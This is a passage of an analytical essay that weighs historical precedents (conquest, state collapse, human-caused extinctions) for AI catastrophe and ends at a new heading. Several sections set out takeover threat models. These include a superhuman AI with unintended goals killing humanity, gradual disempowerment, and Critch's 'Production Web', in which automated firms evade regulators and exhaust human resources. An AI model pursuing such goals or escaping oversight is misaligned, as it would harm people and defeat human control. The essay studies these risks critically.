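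The Spaniards won their quickest victories over the two largest empires in the Americas, not over smaller societies, which suggests that a small lead in weapons and cunning wasn't enough by itself. One likely reason is that an empire had an emperor they could capture, officials who were used to obeying him and subjects who wanted him gone. Florida had no single ruler whose capture would have given them control of the whole region. The Spaniards also had less reason to keep trying where there was no gold, so political structure may not explain all of the difference.

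### The East India Company

Conquest can be slow, and even unplanned. English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 Robert Clive, one of its officers, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000. He had persuaded Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's chief commanders, to keep a large part of that army out of the fighting. The victory brought the company £2.5 million and Clive £234,000.

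In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The money paid for more soldiers, most of them Indian, who conquered more territory. By 1803 the company had an army of about 260,000, and it governed much of India until the British state took over in 1858. A New York Journal of Books review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* describes his view that small bands and private companies with local allies led much of Europe's expansion.

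A firm with shareholders thus became a government. A famine in Bengal in 1769–70 killed between one and ten million people while the company went on collecting taxes. Drought started the famine, but the company had little reason to put Bengalis' lives before its revenue.

William James used Clive as an example of a man who may have changed history, and without him the company might well have taken longer to win Bengal. But its French rival had already tried the same methods. Around 1750 Joseph-François Dupleix, the French governor, was backing claimants to thrones in southern India in return for money and territory. The Mughal empire was breaking up, and many rich men in its provinces would pay for foreign soldiers. If Clive had died young, another European officer would probably have found an opportunity like Plassey eventually.

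### A longer list of analogies

In 2026 the economist James Miller published a much longer catalogue of precedents for an AI catastrophe, written with extensive help from AI. It covers thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with cases from history, biology and technology. The cases include Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese and the East India Company, as well as the Normans, the Bolsheviks, rabbits in Australia and the Stuxnet computer worm.

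The list shows that an outcome is possible, and some of its cases are less familiar than the conquistadors. But Miller gives no rule for choosing them. He set out to find precedents for harm, so the number he found can't show how common such harm is. He even counts defeats as support, citing Napoleon as an example of unmatched power because it took an enormous coalition to remove him. The same case could equally show that coalitions work. A better catalogue would start with a defined set of cases, such as every European expedition to the Americas before 1600, and record what happened to each.

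### Agents or structures?

Each of these conquerors relied on thousands of local soldiers, so the record still contains no case of one person overpowering a society without help. But the conquests do show that a group can start with a tiny share of the power in a region and end up ruling much of that region. Kokotajlo is right that this refutes the view he was answering.

The conquistadors' victories are weaker evidence that particular people made the difference. Kokotajlo himself argues that the conquistadors can't all have been exceptional commanders, since too many of them came from one small part of the world, which is close to saying that they were replaceable. Spanish expeditions had reached the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518, and if Cortés had drowned on the way, someone else would probably have marched on Tenochtitlan within a few years.

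These cases are best described as agents exploiting weak structures. The Aztecs had resentful subjects and hostile neighbours, the Incas had a disputed throne, and Bengal's ruler had a commander ready to betray him. The Portuguese took advantage of a sea that no great power was defending. But these weaknesses didn't bring the states down by themselves. Tlaxcala had hated the Aztecs for decades but couldn't defeat them until a few hundred foreigners arrived.

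## Is the collapse of past states a precedent for AI?

The Spaniards and the East India Company defeated states that were already divided. Many other states broke down without any one conqueror or ruler who was clearly to blame. These may be the most purely structural disasters in history, and they suggest that a society can become too complex or too unequal to survive. That invites a comparison with AI, but a collapse is a rapid loss of political organisation and social complexity, which may or may not kill many people.

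### Why do states collapse?

In *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies become complex by solving problems. A state that fears invasion might hire more soldiers, then tax collectors to pay for the soldiers, then inspectors to watch the tax collectors. Each step makes sense at the time, but the state has to keep paying for all of them. It also tends to try the cheapest solutions first, so later ones achieve less for the money. Eventually it spends everything on maintaining itself and has nothing left for the next crisis.

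Tainter gives American dairy farming as an example of these falling returns. Between 1850 and 1910, farmers raised the yearly output of each cow by 50%, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%. So they must have put about 82% more labour into each cow (1.5 / 0.825 = 1.82), and the extra labour produced about 39% less per hour than the original labour.

Dairy farming survived, so falling returns alone don't cause collapse. Tainter thinks a state can escape by simplifying itself, as the Byzantine Empire did, or by finding new resources, as Europe did with colonies and then fossil fuels. This makes the theory hard to refute, because if a complex state survives, one can usually find a resource that sustained it.

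Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, puts more weight on conflict inside a society. In his theory, the rich take a growing share of income and ordinary people become poorer. Too many wealthy or educated people then compete for too few powerful positions, and some of the losers turn against the government just as it runs short of money. In *Structural-Demographic Theory*, Turchin follows the sociologist Jack Goldstone in comparing revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds slowly until a sudden event releases it.

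In a review of Turchin's book *End Times*, Jehn (2025) describes collapse as the result of shocks of random size testing a society's resilience. Suppose a strong state falls only to a shock that comes once in 500 years on average, and a weak one to a shock that comes once in 50. The strong state has an 18% chance of falling within a century, and the weak one has a 13% chance of lasting that long. A single collapse is therefore poor evidence that a state was weak.

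Turchin's critics doubt that surplus elites matter as much as he thinks. Compact's *End Times* questions whether unemployed graduates decided the Egyptian uprising of 2011, since a far larger number of rural religious Muslims also opposed the government. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation in which about 30% of states collapse through Turchin's mechanism and their neighbours annex the rest. In the simulation, all the largest empires collapse from within, because few rivals are strong enough to conquer them. But the simulation assumes the mechanism, so it can't show that real empires fell that way.

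Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, published *Goliath's Curse* in 2025. He uses "Goliath" to mean a society in which a few people control everyone else's labour and resources by force. According to Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, Kemp thinks such societies need goods like grain that are easy to steal and store, weapons that a few people can monopolise, and land that is hard to leave.

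*The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025) describes Kemp's account of how states fall. Institutions that extract wealth make a society more unequal, and inequality leads to corruption and fights among the elite. This weakens the society so much that the next drought or invasion can bring it down. At Çatalhöyük, a Neolithic town in what is now Turkey, houses were much alike for about 1,000 years. Economists estimate that inequality then doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later people had abandoned the town.

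Kemp found signs of growing inequality before almost every collapse. But many unequal states lasted long, so to show that inequality causes collapse, he would need to show that states fell less often when they were more equal. The evidence from China is closer to such a test. Emperors who took less from their subjects tended to stay on the throne longer, but they could only afford smaller armies, which left them more open to conquest. Competition between states can therefore keep rulers taking from their subjects even where doing so makes the rulers less secure at home.

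### Do states grow more fragile with age?

If these pressures build up over time, old states should be more likely to fall than young ones. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, tested this with methods that medical researchers use to study human lifespans. Kemp was one of the co-authors. They compiled the dates of 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and checked the results against 291 from Seshat, a large historical database. They then estimated the hazard, which is the risk that a state of a given age is about to end:

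hazard at age t = states that end at age t / states that reach age t

If states didn't age, their hazard would stay constant. At 0.5% a year, for example, any state would have a 39% chance of ending within the next century, whether it was new or 300 years old. An earlier study of 42 empires had found a constant hazard, but Scheffer and colleagues found that the hazard rose steeply for about two centuries and then leveled off. In humans, the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years.

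This result also conflicts with an idea from Nassim Taleb quoted in *Theories and Models*, a review of theories of collapse. Taleb's idea is that things without a natural lifespan, including civilisations, "age" in reverse, so the longer they have lasted, the longer we should expect them to continue. In Scheffer and colleagues' data, a state's risk of ending rises over its first two centuries, and after that its age hardly matters.

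Kemp and his co-authors admit several limits to their analysis in *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a Bangladesh Post reprint of their BBC article. Historians could date the end of the Byzantine Empire to 1453, when Constantinople fell to the Turks, to 1204, when crusaders sacked it, or even to its losses in the seventh century. The researchers used early and late dates to allow for this, and the pattern also held when they excluded dynasties, which often end in quarrels over succession. A larger problem for studying mass death is that "termination" includes everything from a coup to the loss of writing and most of the population, so the hazard curve doesn't measure deaths.

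Gaps in the records may explain some of the pattern. A state that lasted only five years was less likely to leave any trace, so young states may look safer than they were. The levelling off after 200 years could also be misleading, because fragile states fall early and the old ones left in the data may have been sturdier from the start. Each surviving state could still have been growing weaker while the average risk stayed level.

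The data also can't show why states aged, and the researchers list inequality, environmental damage and growing complexity only as possible reasons. Some separate evidence suggests that societies lose resilience. The Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, on average 195 years apart. Shortly before these crises, their populations were recovering more slowly from droughts and other shocks. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the archaeologist Tim Kohler, another co-author, says that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that whether they cause a collapse depends on conditions inside the society.

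It isn't clear that this applies to modern states. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reports that the team left out recent states partly because many still exist and partly because they work in fundamentally different ways. *Cliophysics*, a study of African governments, found several patterns, including, in some countries, a risk that was high at first, then steady, then high again.

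### The western Roman Empire

Tainter's main example is the western half of the Roman Empire. Conquest paid well at first, because Rome seized what its victims had saved. Afterwards it had to pay for governing and defending each province out of the yearly harvest. In AD 64 Nero needed money for a war and for rebuilding Rome after the great fire, so he reduced the silver in the main coin from 98% to 93%. Later emperors kept reducing it until the coin was worthless.

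Between 235 and 284 the Roman Empire had 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers. Diocletian and Constantine saved it by doubling the army and enlarging the government, and they raised taxes to pay for both. Some peasants abandoned their land to escape the tax collectors. The government came to depend almost entirely on Germanic troops, and in 476, when it could no longer pay them, they overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

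Kemp could use much of the same account, since by one calculation the late western empire was three quarters of the way to the maximum possible inequality. But the eastern half had many of the same institutions and lasted for centuries longer. It was richer, and Constantinople was very hard to capture. The comparison suggests that costly government and inequality made the west vulnerable but weren't enough to destroy it.

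The end of the western Roman government did not kill most of its people. The population had been falling since the plagues of the second and third centuries, and Tainter blames high taxes for the lack of a recovery. Most people were farmers, and they kept farming under new kings. The city of Rome shrank enormously after it lost its North African grain and suffered repeated sieges, but many of its inhabitants may have left rather than died. The plague of Justinian, which began 65 years after the last western emperor fell, killed far more people.

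Historians such as Peter Brown describe these centuries as a transformation, because Christianity, Latin and Roman law outlasted the emperors. Bryan Ward-Perkins replies that ordinary comforts disappeared. Good pottery and tiled roofs became rare in much of the west, and potters in Britain stopped using the wheel. The two views are partly about different things, since a religion, language or legal system can survive a fall in living standards.

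### The Classic Maya

The Classic Maya lived in dozens of rival kingdoms in what is now Guatemala, Belize, western Honduras and southern Mexico. Between about 750 and 950, kings in the southern lowlands stopped putting up dated monuments and most of the large cities there emptied. Archaeologists have found evidence of severe droughts and frequent wars. The Maya are one of three detailed cases in Tainter (1989), *The collapse of complex societies*. He argues that competition drove the kingdoms to put more and more resources into war and monuments, although none gained a lasting advantage.

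Some archaeologists estimate that the southern lowlands eventually lost as much as 90% of their population. A decline of 1.5% a year would produce that loss in 150 years. People moving away and having fewer children could account for much of a decline that slow, though repeated famines could too. Even if the region had ten million people and every loss had been a death, about 1.4 million people would have died in the first decade. On Steinhardt's figures, 1% of humanity in the eighth century was 2.8 million people, so the deaths would have been about half that threshold.

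Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee's *Questioning Collapse* (2010) brings together scholars who object to the word "collapse" in cases like this. They point out that Maya cities such as Chichén Itzá flourished in the north as the southern ones emptied, that the last independent Maya kingdom survived until 1697, and that millions of people speak Mayan languages today. On this view, farmers stopped supporting kings who could not bring rain or victory, and many moved elsewhere. The argument is persuasive that the Maya survived as a people, but it can't show how many died in the south, because skeletons and abandoned houses rarely reveal whether the missing people starved or left.

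### Were people better off afterwards?

Kemp thinks the collapse of many past states benefited ordinary people. People under Roman rule were about 8 centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and Mediterranean people began to grow taller again after the western empire declined. Kemp attributes such gains to freedom from taxes and forced labour. He accepts that collapse could also do terrible harm, for instance to regions that had specialised in one crop and relied on trade for everything else.

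Height is an unreliable guide to wealth. A comment under Jehn's review quotes the historian Bret Devereaux on research by Willem Jongman and colleagues (2019), which found that Romans grew shorter as the population rose, even though their diet and most other signs of wealth improved. The researchers blamed disease in crowded, well-connected places. Devereaux adds that rich Romans were often cremated, so the surviving skeletons may come mostly from poorer people.

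Life can also improve for survivors when a great many people have died. The Black Death killed up to half of Europe's population, and afterwards labour was scarce and inequality fell. Taller skeletons after a state collapsed could likewise mean that fewer people were sharing the same land.

Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose government collapsed in 1991. He told Wismayer, from memory, that over the next decade mortality fell by 24% and extreme poverty by 20%. But a famine during the fighting in 1991–92 probably killed more than 200,000 Somalis. Comparing the years before the collapse with the years around 2000 leaves out those deaths.

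Kemp also claims that states have killed far more people when they rose than when they fell. The four wars on Steinhardt's strict list partly support this claim. None accompanied the fall of western Rome or the Maya, and the Qin wars founded an empire. However, the Three Kingdoms wars followed the fall of the Han dynasty, and the deaths when the Qing replaced the Ming were part of a collapse as much as a rise. The Chinese censuses are also unreliable and can make the breakdown of a state look like mass death.

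### Dependence on AI

In Jehn's summary, Kemp counts AI, along with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, among the technologies that would make a modern breakdown much deadlier than an ancient one. Kemp also imagines a "Silicon Goliath", in which algorithmic systems crush democracy. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Demographic-Structural Theory*, Turchin has extended his theory to AI that displaces elites. If AI took over the work of lawyers and analysts, for example, more educated people might compete for fewer good positions. In this scenario, the people who lost out would cause the unrest, and the AI wouldn't need any aims of its own.

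Tainter's theory is about human institutions, and applying it to AI is an inference. Suppose a company that runs a power grid starts using AI to predict demand. It then lets the AI balance the supply, dismisses the engineers who used to do that, and adds thousands of small generators that no human team could coordinate. Each step saves money. After ten years the company can't switch the AI off, even if its managers have begun to distrust it.

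If many companies relied on the same AI system, one fault could affect them all. The Late Bronze Age is a closer precedent for this than Rome, because its empires depended on one another for food and tin, and most fell once that trade broke down. Modern supply chains have a similar weakness even without AI. Jehn notes that the 2011 floods in Thailand closed factories on several continents.

Tainter describes how the Byzantine Empire simplified. In the seventh century it lost its richest provinces and could not pay its soldiers, even after halving their pay twice. It simplified only when it could no longer afford anything else, giving soldiers land so that they could support themselves. The government became smaller and cheaper, and the empire later recovered. This worked because soldiers could farm. A society that wanted to give up AI would also need people who could still do the work without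 it, and it might have to accept falling behind its rivals. Tainter calls arms races the classic example of falling returns, because each side quickly matches the other and neither can safely stop.

His theory could also imply that AI might postpone a collapse. It depends on complexity requiring more and more resources, but AI might greatly reduce the resources needed for administration and research. AI would then resemble the fossil fuels that rescued Europe, though it might also make people more dependent on the system that prevented the collapse. The hazard curve is even less useful here because it describes how states changed over two centuries, and AI could change a society within a few years.

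The mildness of some ancient collapses does not show that a modern one would be mild. Most Romans and Maya grew food or lived close to people who did, and a Maya farmer could leave a failing king's territory. Billions of people now depend on fertiliser, electricity and long-distance transport, and have nowhere to go outside the global economy.

Tax systems and bureaucracies also have no aims of their own, whereas an AI system might. In the nearest Roman parallel, the government handed over its defence to a Germanic army, which then removed the emperor. Tainter can explain why the government had no money to pay those soldiers, but not what they chose to do with their power. The soldiers needed Italian farmers to feed them, so they had a reason to keep the farmers alive. Rulers or AI systems that could do without human labour would not have that reason. Some AI researchers call this worry gradual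 disempowerment.

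## What do the extinctions caused by humans show?

Humans have long been able to do without most other animals. People who hunted mammoths or cleared forests could eat other food once the animals were gone, and many species died out although hardly anyone wanted them to. Writers who fear an AI takeover often cite these extinctions as a precedent. They argue that AI systems far more capable than people could wipe out humanity in the same way, without malice and perhaps without much interest in humans.

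No war, famine or epidemic in recorded history has come close to killing everyone, so anyone who wants to study how a species dies out has to look at other species.

### What killed the large mammals?

Most of the world's largest land animals went extinct between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, including the giant ground sloths, a giant marsupial and most species of elephant. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating mammal that weighed at least a tonne, of which only 11 survived to the year 1000. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* puts the normal extinction rate at about one per species per million years. At that rate, about three of the 57 species would have gone extinct in 50,000 years, but 46 did.

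Steinhardt also states that around 34% of all mammals went extinct. That seems inconsistent with Svenning and colleagues' finding that very few small mammals died out, since most mammal species are small. The 34% figure probably applies only to larger animals.

In a 2006 review of the possible causes, the palaeontologists Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky thought that a mass extinction of large, slow-breeding animals would have been very unlikely without humans, but that the changing climate affected when and where species died out, and perhaps how many. Steinhardt summarises their view as being that climate caused most of the losses in Eurasia, while humans caused nearly all of those in Australia and on most islands. In North America, humans were the main cause and climate made the losses worse. A 2012 study, *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people*, likewise found that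 human arrival and climate together explained the pattern of extinctions on five landmasses better than either alone.

Svenning and colleagues give climate a much smaller role. Ice sheets had advanced and retreated many times before without selectively killing off large animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through every earlier change of climate. The extinctions also came at different times in different places. They occurred mainly 60,000–40,000 years ago in Australia, began 20,000–15,000 years ago in the Americas, and reached Madagascar about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600 years ago. Where no earlier kind of human had lived, the well-dated extinctions all happened around or after the time modern humans arrived.

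Spores from fungi that grow on dung provide another way to date the decline. They became scarce in eastern North America about 14,000–13,000 years ago, before the sudden cold period that some researchers blame for the extinctions there.

Living animals also carry traces of the decline in their DNA. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139 large mammal species to estimate how their numbers had changed. More than 90% of the species had declined severely, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the declines matched the spread of humans better than changes in climate. However, a change in how much separate herds interbreed can leave a genetic signal similar to that of a decline. The genome study and the 2024 review are also not fully independent, since some researchers worked on both.

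Researchers still disagree about whether the climate or humans caused the extinctions. *Destructive by nature?* cites two recent modelling studies, one by Stewart and colleagues, who blame the climate, and one by Lemoine and colleagues, who blame humans. Lemoine also co-wrote the 2024 review. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* accepts that environmental change influenced which species were vulnerable, and *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* calls the evidence from South America inconclusive.

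Direct evidence of hunting is patchy. In Australia, archaeologists have found no kill sites and only a few bones that seemed to show butchery. *Australia's First Peoples* concludes that someone cut one of these, from an extinct kangaroo, after it had dried out or fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils. This weakens the evidence for hunting but doesn't suggest that people didn't hunt, because few bones survive from that time.

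Large animals can also decline without humans causing it. SciTechDaily's *Africa's Giant Herbivores Were Disappearing Millions of Years Before Humans* (2026) reports that these animals began to decline before humans could hunt them. But a decline over millions of years in Africa doesn't explain why so many species vanished elsewhere soon after people arrived. Humans were probably the main cause overall, though this is less certain in northern Eurasia than on islands.

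### Hunting, lost habitat and introduced species

People can destroy a species by killing it, by changing the land it lives on, or by bringing in other animals and diseases. Svenning and colleagues think hunting was the main cause of the large mammal extinctions, because the other mechanisms can't explain why the biggest animals suffered most on every continent. Hunters took big animals for their meat, and big animals breed too slowly to replace heavy losses.

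All three mechanisms affected the birds of New Zealand. Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300 and found moas, flightless birds that could weigh over 200 kilograms and took years to mature. The settlers hunted them to extinction within about 150 years. Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated in 2014 that New Zealand had no more than about 2,000 people before the moas were gone. Haast's eagle, which preyed on moas, died out too. The settlers also burned large areas of forest, and the rats that came with them ate the eggs and chicks of small birds.

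European settlers later brought cats, stoats and more rats. In 1894 the government opened a lighthouse on Stephens Island, the last home of a small flightless wren. Cats arrived at about the same time, and within a few years the wren was extinct. Nobody planned this, and the person who brought the cats may not have known the bird existed.

Some extinctions were more deliberate. The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, disappeared from mainland Australia after people introduced dingoes. It survived in Tasmania, where European farmers blamed it for killing sheep. Between 1888 and 1909 the Tasmanian government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines, and the last known one died in a zoo in 1936. The government was trying to reduce the thylacine population, though not necessarily to eliminate it.

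Habitat loss is now the largest threat to endangered species. Steinhardt sorted about 780 of them by the main danger they faced, using data from 2010. Habitat destruction accounted for roughly 360, invasive species and diseases for 250, hunting and fishing for 130, and climate change, pollution and natural disasters for 40. A farmer who drains a marsh can kill the frogs there without ever encountering them, so habitat destruction fits the usual warnings about destruction without malice better than hunting does.

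### Why most predators don't exterminate their prey

Lynxes that eat mainly hares can't easily wipe them out, because when hares become scarce, lynxes starve and the hares recover. Over generations, the hares that escape also pass on the traits that helped them, and a more dangerous predator makes this selection stronger. Steinhardt concludes that a predator usually exterminates its prey only if the prey has not adapted to it and the predator can live on something else. Similarly, a disease that kills too many of its hosts runs out of them, unless it can also live in another species.

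Humans met both conditions. They ate plants, fish and small game, so they didn't starve when mammoths became rare, and they could still kill any mammoth they came across. Adult mammals that weighed several tonnes had few natural predators, so they had probably relied on their size for safety, but size gave them little protection against groups of humans with spears, traps and fire.

The animals of Africa and southern Asia had lived alongside earlier humans for hundreds of thousands of years or more, which may be why more of them survived. Animals in Australia and the Americas had no such experience. It is hard to tell how much this mattered. Computer models of ancient hunting give very different results depending on how wary the modelers assume the prey was.

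A species does not need great intelligence to drive others extinct. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the native forest birds. The birds had evolved without such a predator, and the snake could live on lizards when birds ran short. This case weakens the common lesson from human-caused extinctions, that more intelligent species destroy less intelligent ones. Steinhardt looked for research on whether more intelligent mammals tend to drive other species extinct and found none. The closest was a 2022 study by Dembitzer and colleagues, which reported that more intelligent mammals were less likely to go extinct.

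### Neanderthals and other humans

The Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread across Europe. Other kinds of human disappeared at roughly the same time, including *Homo floresiensis* on the Indonesian island of Flores. If modern humans were responsible, these are the closest known cases to what people fear from AI, because the victims, like modern humans, made tools and planned hunts.

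But researchers disagree about the cause. There is little evidence of violence between modern humans and Neanderthals. One Neanderthal skeleton from Shanidar Cave in Iraq has a rib wound that a thrown spear could have made, and some researchers suspect that a modern human threw it. There is much stronger evidence that the two groups interbred, since most people outside Africa have around 2% Neanderthal DNA. Modern humans may also have taken the best hunting grounds or brought new diseases.

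Neanderthals might have died out without any competition. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated small Neanderthal populations without modern humans. Inbreeding, trouble finding mates and random swings in births and deaths were enough to wipe out even populations of several thousand within 10,000 years. In a 2017 model by Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman, modern humans had no advantage except that more of them kept arriving from Africa, and they still replaced the Neanderthals.

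These models show only what could have happened. Neanderthals had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be a striking coincidence if they had died out from bad luck just after modern humans arrived. Modern humans probably contributed to their extinction, but that doesn't mean they were cleverer or set out to replace the Neanderthals.

Neanderthals are also evidence against the idea that individual intelligence made modern humans so destructive. Their brains were about as large as ours, and they hunted elephants. *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* compares simulations with estimates of past vegetation. For the two to match without people burning the land, Neanderthal hunting would have had to reduce the amount of plants that large animals ate by 20–25%, and hunting by modern humans early in the current warm period by 80–90%. The later period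 already had fewer large animals, so the difference doesn't reflect skill alone. Svenning and colleagues attribute the greater impact of modern humans to denser populations and changes in culture.

### The gorilla problem

The computer scientist Stuart Russell coined the term "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. Russell asks whether people could keep their power and independence in a world with more intelligent machines.

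Gorillas have suffered from hunting, forest clearance and Ebola, mostly because of people who had nothing against them. But gorillas are still alive, so the comparison with AI is mainly about control. Thanks to park guards and vets, the number of mountain gorillas has grown from about 620 in the late 1980s to more than 1,000 now, though their survival still depends on human decisions they can't influence.

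Russell doesn't treat the comparison as proof that AI will be harmful. He illustrates how it could be with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A capable machine with a badly chosen goal could likewise give people exactly what they asked for, with terrible results. Russell therefore wants developers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and try to learn it. If that worked, people might not end up like the gorillas even if machines became much more intelligent.

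Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and say it gave humans power over other animals. They expect a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods to want things its makers never intended. Even if it didn't hate humans, they might die because its factories and power stations had made the planet uninhabitable, because it wanted to use the materials they depend on, or because it didn't want them to build a rival AI.

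The history of extinction supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It shows that indifference can be as deadly as malice, and that a species can lose control of its future to another that barely notices it. But their argument also depends on the claim that an AI would be indifferent to people, which this history can't show.

### A superior agent or a shared resource?

Both sides of the debate about structural causes can cite the extinction of the mammoths. A species with better tools and plans helped to destroy another, which is what people fear from a superhuman agent (a hypothetical AI system that pursues goals and outperforms humans at planning, persuasion, research and coordination). But humans acted as thousands of separate bands rather than as a single agent, and no band could have killed all the mammoths or had any reason to want them extinct.

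As an invented example, suppose ten bands hunt a population of 1,000 mammoths that grows by 3% a year. If each band kills three a year, the number of mammoths stays the same. If each kills four, the mammoths are gone in about 47 years:

mammoths next year = 1.03 × mammoths this year − 40

If one band notices the problem and goes back to killing three, the mammoths last about 50 years. If that band stops hunting mammoths, the mammoths last about 61 years. A band that holds back therefore gives up meat and only delays the extinction. Deer would be safer, since 1,000 deer that increased by 30% a year could survive losing 300 a year.

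The example assumes that the bands keep killing the same number of mammoths even when few are left, which real hunters might not have managed. No one knows whether ancient hunters tried to limit their kills. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this kind of problem the "tragedy of the commons" in 1968. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that many communities had avoided it by agreeing on rules and enforcing them. That would have been much harder for bands spread across a continent, especially if the decline took thousands of years and no generation saw much of it.

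On this account, the extinction had a structural cause, because other hunters in the same position would have done the same. Yet humans were still the main danger to the mammoths. If many AI systems competed for land and electricity, they might similarly destroy humanity even if none of them had that goal, and shutting down one system might change little. That would be both a structural catastrophe and an AI takeover, the combination Krueger warned about.

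The extinction of the mammoths is a poor precedent, though, for a takeover in which a single AI system defeats the world according to a plan. Hunters coordinated closely within a band, but there is no sign that they did so across a continent.

### Where the comparison is weakest

Unlike mammoths, which had no part in creating humans, AI developers choose how to train their systems, can test them before release and can decide not to build them at all. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well. They compare this with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Good results in training therefore don't guarantee that a system has the goals its developers wanted.

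This is a serious objection to assuming that developers will succeed. But natural selection had no intentions and couldn't examine a failed result or change its method, whereas developers can do both. Dog breeding is arguably a better comparison in that respect, since people deliberately turned wolves into animals that mostly suit them. Its weakness as a comparison is that the breeders were always more capable than the dogs.

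Many species also survived the spread of humans. Small, fast-breeding animals did well, and a few large ones survived because people found them useful. The aurochs died out in the wild but lives on as domestic cattle. Humans breed slowly, like mammoths, but like rats they are numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything. But numbers alone don't reliably protect a species. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century. Commercial hunters used the telegraph to learn where the birds were nesting and railways to ship them to market, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914.

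People can also understand what is happening to them and organise against it, which pigeons could not do. This helps only if they notice the danger while they still have enough power to respond.

A more capable species can also come to care about the others. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s the number of European bison has grown by more than 16,000% and the number of grey wolves in Europe by more than 1,800%, partly because people have become more tolerant of them. An AI system might value human life too, but bison and wolves did nothing to make people more tolerant, and about 47% of living mammal species that weigh at least 10 kilograms are still threatened with extinction.

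## Which causes of past disasters carry over to AI?

Companies and governments are building AI under some of the same conditions that led to past wars and famines. They compete with each other, they often look after people partly because they need them, and they struggle to agree on limits. Because these conditions can cause disasters again even when the technology is new, the best case for applying the historical record to AI starts from them and doesn't require AI to resemble a plague or an army.

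### Competition

Dafoe argues that competition limits what societies can choose. Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices do. Its opponents have long said that a new technology merely opens a door, but Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, its rivals have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Leaders often anticipate this, so they feel the pressure even in peacetime.

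His main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without firearms for about 200 years. Some historians think this account is exaggerated, because Japanese lords kept matchlocks throughout the period. But Japan had fallen far behind in weapons by 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships to demand trade, and it could no longer keep the West out. After 15 years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

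But Japan held out for two centuries. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, points out that it could do so only because it was an island. AI companies have no such protection from one another. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined in modern times. He thinks a few people's ideas and character matter a great deal at pivotal moments, which was one of his reasons for joining Google DeepMind.

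### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes disasters in a multipolar world, where many powerful actors compete and none dominates. He is interested in "robust agent-agnostic processes", which tend to continue whichever people, companies or machines carry out the steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's.

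Critch's main story, the "Production Web", goes like this:

1. Researchers publish a method that combines language and planning. Software companies use it to build management assistants, and managers find that the software can run their staff for them.
2. Companies that don't use the software fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry adopt it.
3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and similar industries trade more and more with each other, until they need nothing from anyone else. Software and robots replace almost all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
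4. The companies sell people cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that they do harm. They stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they need.
5. People realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.
6. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

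In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. All three versions end the same way. Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat, because it keeps replacing slow producers with faster ones, whatever the order of events.

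Critch thinks one could also describe the disaster as the work of many agents. The two descriptions suggest different remedies. Developers could build AI systems that care about human survival, or governments could reduce the pressure to compete. He thinks both are probably necessary.

The story illustrates an economy that is hard to divert, but Critch wrote all three endings, so their agreement isn't evidence that a real economy would be that hard to divert. One commenter, who calls the post one of the most important on AI risk, still thinks it assumes too much efficiency. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers can object to automation. Another commenter replies that the biggest dangers do come from AI systems with their own aims. The Production Web arguably needs such systems too, because its companies follow goals that their human founders never chose.

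### When institutions no longer need people

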